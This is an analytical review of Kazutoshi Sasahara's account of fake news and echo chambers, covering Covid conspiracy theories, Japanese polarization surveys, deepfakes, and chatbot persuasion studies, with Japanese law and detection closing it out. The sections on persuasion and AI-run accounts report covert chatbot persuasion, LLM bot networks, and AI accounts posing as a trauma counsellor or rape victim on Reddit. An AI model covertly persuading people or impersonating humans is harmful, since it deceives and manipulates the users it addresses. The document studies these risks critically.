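### Covid-19 and the 2021 edition

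In his June 2020 essay, Sasahara turned to the pandemic and compared how two conspiracy theories spread on Twitter. One held that Bill Gates wanted to use Covid vaccines to implant microchips for surveillance, and the other was the much older claim that vaccines cause autism. He collected tweets containing related keywords, mapped who retweeted whom, and used the pattern of retweets to divide users into communities.

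The autism theory circulated mainly inside one community, as the echo chamber account predicts, while the Gates theory reached several. Most users in the Gates network were retweeted by only a few people, but a handful were retweeted by an enormous number. Sasahara suggested that the theory might be reaching people who would not normally believe such things, and that controlling the influence of the most retweeted accounts was the key to slowing it. He said he was still analysing the details.

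The main weakness is the reliance on keywords. A tweet that mocks the microchip theory contains the same words as one that promotes it, and the essay does not separate the two, so some of the communities in the map may have been mocking the theory.

If the Gates theory did win over new communities, links between communities would have carried the falsehood to people whom an echo chamber would have shielded from it. That would weaken the case for unexpected ties as a remedy. Sasahara nevertheless ended the essay by recommending social networks designed to discourage echo chambers, along with better literacy, which he called a "vaccine".

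Sasahara identifies only one addition to the July 2021 pocket edition, his study of what tweets reveal about their writers. The National Diet Library's record of the edition does not list the changes. The edition is 15 pages longer, but its pages are smaller, so the page count does not show how much he added.

### Does the account fit Japan?

Most of the evidence in Sasahara's talks comes from the United States, which has two hostile parties and openly partisan media. At the 2019 meeting, the legal scholar Narihara warned against overestimating online fake news even there. In a survey about the 2016 election, only 13.8% of American voters named social media as their main source of political news. Narihara urged Japan to collect its own evidence before choosing its policies.

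Shirasaki argued that political fake news mattered less in Japan. Fact-checkers identified only five fakes on Twitter during the 2017 general election. For the 2019 upper house election, they rated three claims false, five inaccurate and one misleading. These counts depend on how many claims the checkers examined, so they are weak evidence of how much false news circulated.

Shirasaki's explanations are more persuasive. The language barrier hinders foreign interference, and Japanese voters are not split between two big parties of left and right. In a 2012 survey, more than 70% of respondents saw no party bias in the television news, newspaper or online news they used most. Few voters used the internet to decide how to vote. Taniguchi and Omori (2023), in *人々の政治コミュニケーション*, similarly found in a July 2022 survey that very few people of any age actively sought information through social media.

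The most direct challenge came from the economist Tatsuo Tanaka and Satoshi Hamaya, whose book *ネットは社会を分断しない* ("The Internet Does Not Divide Society") appeared in 2019. In *Does the Internet cause polarization?*, Tanaka (2019) describes a panel survey on the same question. It questioned 100,000 Japanese internet users in August 2017, and about 50,000 of them answered again six months later.

Respondents gave their views on ten issues, such as nuclear power and amending the pacifist Article 9 of the constitution. Tanaka averaged the answers into a score from -3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). The median was -0.2, and he measured polarization as the distance from it:

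polarization = |ideology score − (−0.2)|

Someone with a score of 1.0 therefore has a polarization of 1.2. Social media users were more polarized than non-users, either because social media polarizes people or because people with strong opinions are keener to use it. To tell these explanations apart, Tanaka compared 3,260 people who started using Facebook, Twitter or blogs between the surveys with 12,682 who used none of them. If social media polarizes people, the new users should have moved further from the middle.

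They did not. None of the estimated effects (+0.011 for Facebook, -0.005 for Twitter and -0.013 for blogs) was statistically significant. The margins of error rule out an average increase of more than about 0.05. For comparison, people in their 70s scored 0.22 higher than people in their 20s, who use social media more.

The exception was people who already had a polarization score of 1.1 or more, whom Tanaka called radicals. Those who started using Twitter moved another 0.13 away from the middle. He found this after splitting the sample by sex, education and income, so it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it fits the American finding that a tiny minority shares most fake news.

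Tanaka goes too far in concluding that the overall effect of the internet was "moderation". Moderates who started using Twitter became slightly more moderate, but the result was only weakly significant, and only after he left out people who had joined for political reasons. Six months is also a short time, and people who first joined Twitter in 2017 may differ from those who had used it for years. The survey didn't measure belief in false claims or dislike of opponents. The left–right scale may also not suit Japan well, since the SmartNews Media Research Institute noted in 2023 that it had become harder to describe the country's divisions as conservative versus progressive.

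Other Japanese surveys did find effects. Tsuji and Saito found a significant link between internet use and polarized opinions in a November 2017 web survey. But they surveyed people only once, and Tanaka had also found such a link before he followed people over time. Shirasaki used a panel survey around the 2019 election to study people whose online surroundings favoured the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Their attitudes to two smaller parties shifted, as did their attitudes on two issues that most respondents did not consider central to the election, foreign workers and the relocation of an American base in Okinawa.

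Tanaka's result is strong evidence that social media was not quickly dividing the Japanese public as a whole. It is weaker evidence against Sasahara's account of fake news, because a falsehood can spread among a small group, or cause a run on toilet paper, without changing anyone's political views.

In July 2022, Kunihiro Miyazaki, Sasahara and colleagues published a study of one such group, vaccine opponents, and reported aggressive, toxic replies to other Twitter users in both English and Japanese. Twitter is a poor guide to the wider public, however. In *Japan's Twitter Sphere does not Reflect Public Opinions*, Tanihara and Odanaka found that more than half of the posts mentioning the Liberal Democratic Party during the 2021 election opposed it, although the party won the election.

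Toxic replies are a different problem from isolation. In the preface to a 2022 book on online division, Tanaka blamed the state of online debate mainly on the internet giving everyone the greatest possible power to broadcast their views. If that is right, introducing people to more strangers could make the arguments worse.

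## Generative AI and Sasahara's revised account, 2023 to 2026

The first edition of the book came out four years before ChatGPT. In his 2022 essay for the Japanese Psychological Association, Sasahara predicted that anyone would soon be able to make convincing fake articles and videos. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could already write like a person. In March that year, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was easy to spot because Zelensky hardly moved and the voice was too low, but Sasahara wrote that the thought of a better one sent a chill down his spine.

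He was right about the tools. It is much harder to assess his fear that people would misuse them and push society towards an "infocalypse", the researcher Aviv Ovadya's word for a future in which nobody can believe any information.

### How the account changed

Sasahara's next book, *ディープフェイクの衝撃* ("The Impact of Deepfakes"), came out in March 2023. Deepfakes are realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of people, made with deep learning, a form of AI. The subtitle refers to both destruction and creation, and the publisher's summary in the National Diet Library's record mentions beautiful AI illustrations as well as forged speeches by politicians.

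Two months later, on the last slide of his May 2023 talk to the communications ministry, Sasahara added ChatGPT to his framework as a new echo and a new filter. It is an echo because it learned from the web and can amplify the web's errors and biases, while machine-made content comes to far outnumber what users write. It is a filter because people increasingly think with material that ChatGPT wrote or helped them write. He added that it is too convenient and pleasant to give up.

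Both words have changed meaning here. Someone using ChatGPT alone has no group to echo their views, and a chatbot writes its own answer instead of selecting from what other people have written. The slide in effect presents two new hypotheses, that chatbots repeat falsehoods and that they narrow people's thinking, and Sasahara offered no data for either.

His remedies changed too. In the same talk he recommended "inoculation", which means showing people weak examples of manipulation so that they learn to resist it. He also recommended prompts that remind users to think about accuracy, to counter the inattentive sharing that Pennycook described.

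By September 2024 he had become less confident in education. In Tokyo Tech's interview *Redesigning the Information Society* (2024), he said that reason and education alone could not solve the problem and that people needed technology to help them judge. His laboratory had shown about 300 people a random mix of real and deepfake images, with a warning whenever an AI detector classified an image as fake. He said that the timing, frequency and form of the warnings had a significant effect on curbing the spread of deepfakes, but gave no figures.

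In his December 2024 comment for the Keio symposium, Sasahara turned to the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss any genuine recording as fake. He argued that if nobody can tell true information from false, calling it true or false becomes meaningless. He called for technology that proves where digital content came from, better detection of AI-made content, more teaching of media literacy and up-to-date laws.

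His current research is about trust. researchmap lists a state grant for a project on designing "trust-oriented social AI", from October 2025 to March 2031. In a post about the project's first meeting, Sasahara introduced the idea of "trust readiness" and wondered how to develop it and turn it into technology. He also continues to explain fake news to the public, for example in a January 2026 Japanese television special about deception.

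### Cheaper fakes and what people believe

In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for a partnership of governments, Şimşek (2026) points out that fabricating information costs less than verifying it. A journalist may need hours to check a fake that took seconds to make.

Some evidence suggests that propagandists benefit from generative AI. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it started using AI. After adopting it, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the older ones.

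AI also weakens the language barrier, which Shirasaki thought protected Japan from foreign interference. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *情報戦・認知戦ニュースレター 9* (2026) describes 20 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam, that post AI-made videos. In one video, a woman with an Australian accent attacks immigration policy, and a similar video on another page uses a British accent. The same people could make a Japanese version.

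Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued against alarm over generative AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that the web already holds far more misinformation than people read, because most people don't look for it, so adding more makes little difference. They thought that making it more convincing would have little effect either, since crude fakes already satisfy those who want them. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more effective.

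The disagreement is about whether supply or demand limits how much false information people take in. In chapter 4 of his book, Sasahara treats limited attention as a weakness when people are overloaded with information. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that it is also partly a protection, because people never see most of the new fakes.

Later evidence mostly supports them on fake images and videos. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that whoever made the deceptive ones could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. In 2025, Simon and Altay still thought the fears were exaggerated, though the title of their essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, suggests they thought this could change.

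A study that Sasahara cited at Keio is perhaps the best argument against concentrating on fakes. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how much different Facebook posts had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against Covid. Posts that fact-checkers had not flagged, such as a news story about the real death of a healthy doctor two weeks after vaccination, had 46 times the total effect of posts flagged as false.

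Japanese fact-checks show a similar mixture. The Japan Fact-check Center's *沖縄県知事選をめぐるファクトチェック* (2026), its newsletter of 30 August, includes six checks, only two of which are of AI-made items. One is an imitation of a candidate's poster in the Okinawa governor's election, and the other is a video of fireworks shaped like a cartoon character. The fireworks video had more than 2.2 million views, as did an ordinary text post falsely claiming that Okinawa's governor had decided to move an American base to Henoko. A two-year-old video of a manhole cover blowing off in heavy rain had slightly more views than either. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these six checks don't show how common AI fakes are.

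The next day, the Japan Fact-check Center examined a video of a bear eating bread. Someone had left 39 kilograms of sliced bread along a road in a national park in Tottori in August 2026, and the ten-second video then appeared on X with a comment that this might be terrorism. The opening image matched a genuine photograph of the bread, but the rest was made with Grok Imagine, X's AI tool, as a label on the video indicated. The governor said that no bear had come to eat the bread. The post still received 190 reposts and more than 20,000 views, and some people who replied took it seriously, including one who suspected foreigners.

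The AI made the story more vivid, but the real bread had already given people a reason to be suspicious. In Wardle's scheme, the video falls somewhere between manipulated content and false context.

The lower house election of February 2026 is a bigger test. During the campaign, the Japan News editorial *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026) warned that false information was spreading "unabated" and that many people blamed generative AI. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* reports on a fake video of two party leaders beside a communist-style logo, and on a YouTube channel with nearly six million views that showed AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics.

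Such figures show that AI content was popular, but not how many viewers believed it or voted differently because of it. An invented grandmother can also express an opinion without making a false claim. GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), a study of the same election conducted with the AI company NABLAS, cautions that using AI does not make something disinformation and that people often share such content without malice.

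The liar's dividend, which Sasahara worried about at Keio, doesn't require anybody to believe a fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 Americans in a study published in 2024. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became common, so the result for video could well be different now.

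The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), a study for Japan's communications ministry, suggests that denial also works without AI. It analysed 3.36 million X posts from October and November 2025 that contained keywords related to false information. Many attacked the source of a claim, and the researchers feared that this would make people reject correct information too. But people who post about false information are likely to be accusing someone of it, so the choice of keywords probably explains part of the result.

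### Persuasion without sharing

Sasahara's 2018 account is about messages that people pass on to each other. There is strong evidence that a chatbot can change someone's mind without anyone sharing anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study led by Hackenburg (*Science*, December 2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, helps explain why. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and tailoring the argument to the person mattered much less. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

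Secret persuasion seems to be far weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

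One likely reason is that a covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, whereas an open one can devote a whole conversation to it. The experiment covered only one policy, so it doesn't show that hidden bias is always harmless. But the effect was tiny in the closest thing to a direct test of Sasahara's worry that people absorb a chatbot's views through everyday use.

These results are hard to reconcile with his simulation of echo chambers. In the simulation, opinions far from a user's own have no influence, but the openly persuasive chatbot moved people towards a view they had rejected.

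A theory of spread through networks also relies on the wrong measures for studying conversations with chatbots. Researchers count retweets and map who follows whom because a rumour does more damage when each person who hears it passes it to several others. Private conversations with a chatbot produce no retweets and don't depend on like-minded friends. Their reach depends on how many people use the chatbot and are willing to discuss the subject with it, and the company that runs it can change the answers for all of them at once.

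You could add a chatbot to the simulation as an account that everybody follows. But then the ties between users, which Sasahara's explanation mostly depends on, would matter much less. They would still matter when people repeat to their friends what the chatbot told them.

### Accounts that can argue

Unlike the reposting bots of 2018, an account run by a language model can write its own posts and answer whoever replies.

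In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found an early example on Twitter, a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. Some accounts had given the network away by posting ChatGPT's refusals, which identified the text as coming from an AI language model. Software for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. A more careful operator would have deleted the refusals, so nobody knows how many such networks exist.

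Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tested such accounts on Reddit. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. According to the researchers' draft, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The rate would probably be lower elsewhere, because people in that forum are unusually open to persuasion. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish the results.

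In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, including Menczer, warned of "swarms" of AI accounts that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and imitate a grassroots movement. They based this forecast on what the technology can do, not on a count of accounts in use. It fits Sasahara's explanation, because a swarm creates the false impression that many people agree, which triggers the bandwagon effect.

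Sasahara's published research has not yet covered this change. The Institute of Science Tokyo's list of his papers up to October 2025 includes none on accounts run by language models. It does include a study with Wentao Xu and others of how people and bots interacted in English, Japanese and German on Twitter and Reddit during the war in Ukraine.

Bot detection was already unreliable when bots only reposted links, and posting patterns help less when an account can behave like a person. This makes it harder to suspend bots accurately, as Sasahara recommended in 2019. Outsiders also can't easily check the results, because researchers face "increasing barriers" to platform data, according to the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of OSoMe, Menczer's observatory at Indiana University.

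### Do chatbots echo and filter?

The evidence for the echo hypothesis depends heavily on what people ask chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false claims from "Pravda", a network of sites that relays Russian state media and also operates in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites NewsGuard's finding that the claims appeared in 33% of answers. But when Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues ran a test in 2025, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They found that chatbots used Pravda sites mostly for obscure questions that reliable sources hadn't covered.

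This suggests the danger is greatest where good information is scarce. Fraudsters already seem to be trying to exploit chatbots' use of websites. The Japan Fact-check Center's *生成AIを使ったオンライン詐欺* (2026) cites a newspaper report that they build copies of real sites for AI to consult.

Even trained people may accept a chatbot's error without the influence of a network of like-minded friends. Yamashita (2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用*, reports a French study in which 44% of trainee doctors believed in diseases that an AI had made up.

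The results on filtering are mixed. In 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions with a search chatbot than with conventional web search, and that a chatbot that shared their opinions made this worse. In 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported 21 studies of Google, ChatGPT and other search tools. People tended to phrase searches in line with what they already believed, and the narrow answers they got did little to change their minds. When the researchers altered the tools to give broader answers, people revised their beliefs more.

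Chatbots can also give people information they would not have looked for. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. The participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Sasahara had said at Keio that modern conspiracy theories are difficult to counter with a single fact. Unlike a fact-checking article, the chatbot could give each person many facts about their particular version of the theory.

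So "filter" describes some uses of chatbots but not the technology as a whole. Whether the word fits depends partly on the product's design and the user's question. These studies don't show how years of everyday use affect the range of information people see.

### Law, detection and warnings in Japan

The Information Distribution Platform Act, Japan's main new law in this area, deals with only part of the problem. Since April 2025, it has required the largest platforms to publish their rules for removing posts. They must also normally respond within seven days when someone asks them to remove a post that violates that person's rights, for example by defaming them. The law does not ban falsehoods as such. Tottori prefecture said it would ask for posts of AI-made bears to be removed, but the deadline probably would not apply to a post showing a bear eating bread, because it does not defame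 anyone.

The government has put more effort into technology. In its report for the communications ministry, PwC calls countermeasures urgent because AI-generated falsehoods are having a large effect on politics and society. Its examples, such as fake politicians and invented disaster footage, are mainly about what could happen.

Cloud Watch's *NEC、AIによる偽・誤情報判別支援技術の実証を継続* (2026) reports that the ministry chose the electronics company NEC for a third year of work on AI that helps people judge whether content is true. NEC is also one of nine organisations, including Fujitsu, that together planned to finish a fact-checking platform by March 2026, according to Tempo's *Japanese Consortium Develops AI for Information Verification* (2025).

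In *MAFT-AH*, NEC researchers Matsunaga, Oiso and colleagues describe a system in which several AI programs divide up a fact-check and a person clarifies what the claim means. They don't want to leave fact-checking to AI alone because real claims are often ambiguous or lack enough evidence. General chatbots are not a good substitute for such a system. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *情報戦・認知戦ニュースレター 8* (2026) reports that they often fail to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora once someone removes the watermark.

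Proving that something is genuine may be more practical than catching every fake. The programme for the ministry's March 2026 event, *成果発信イベント* (2026), lists the Originator Profile group as an exhibitor. The group is developing a way for readers to verify who published a web page, the kind of authenticity technology Sasahara asked for at Keio. It could reduce the liar's dividend for news organisations that join, but it can't help with a genuine video from a passer-by who hasn't joined.

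Labels are the simplest measure, but they may have little effect. The University of Tokyo team that analysed X posts also showed videos to 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India, some with a strong warning message and some with a discreet label. Discreet labels, which most platforms use, had only a limited effect on how wary people were. This is consistent with Sasahara's finding that the form of a warning matters, and with the fact that some people took the bear seriously despite the label. The team concluded that Japan also needs education about cognitive biases, as Sasahara had told the same ministry in 2019.
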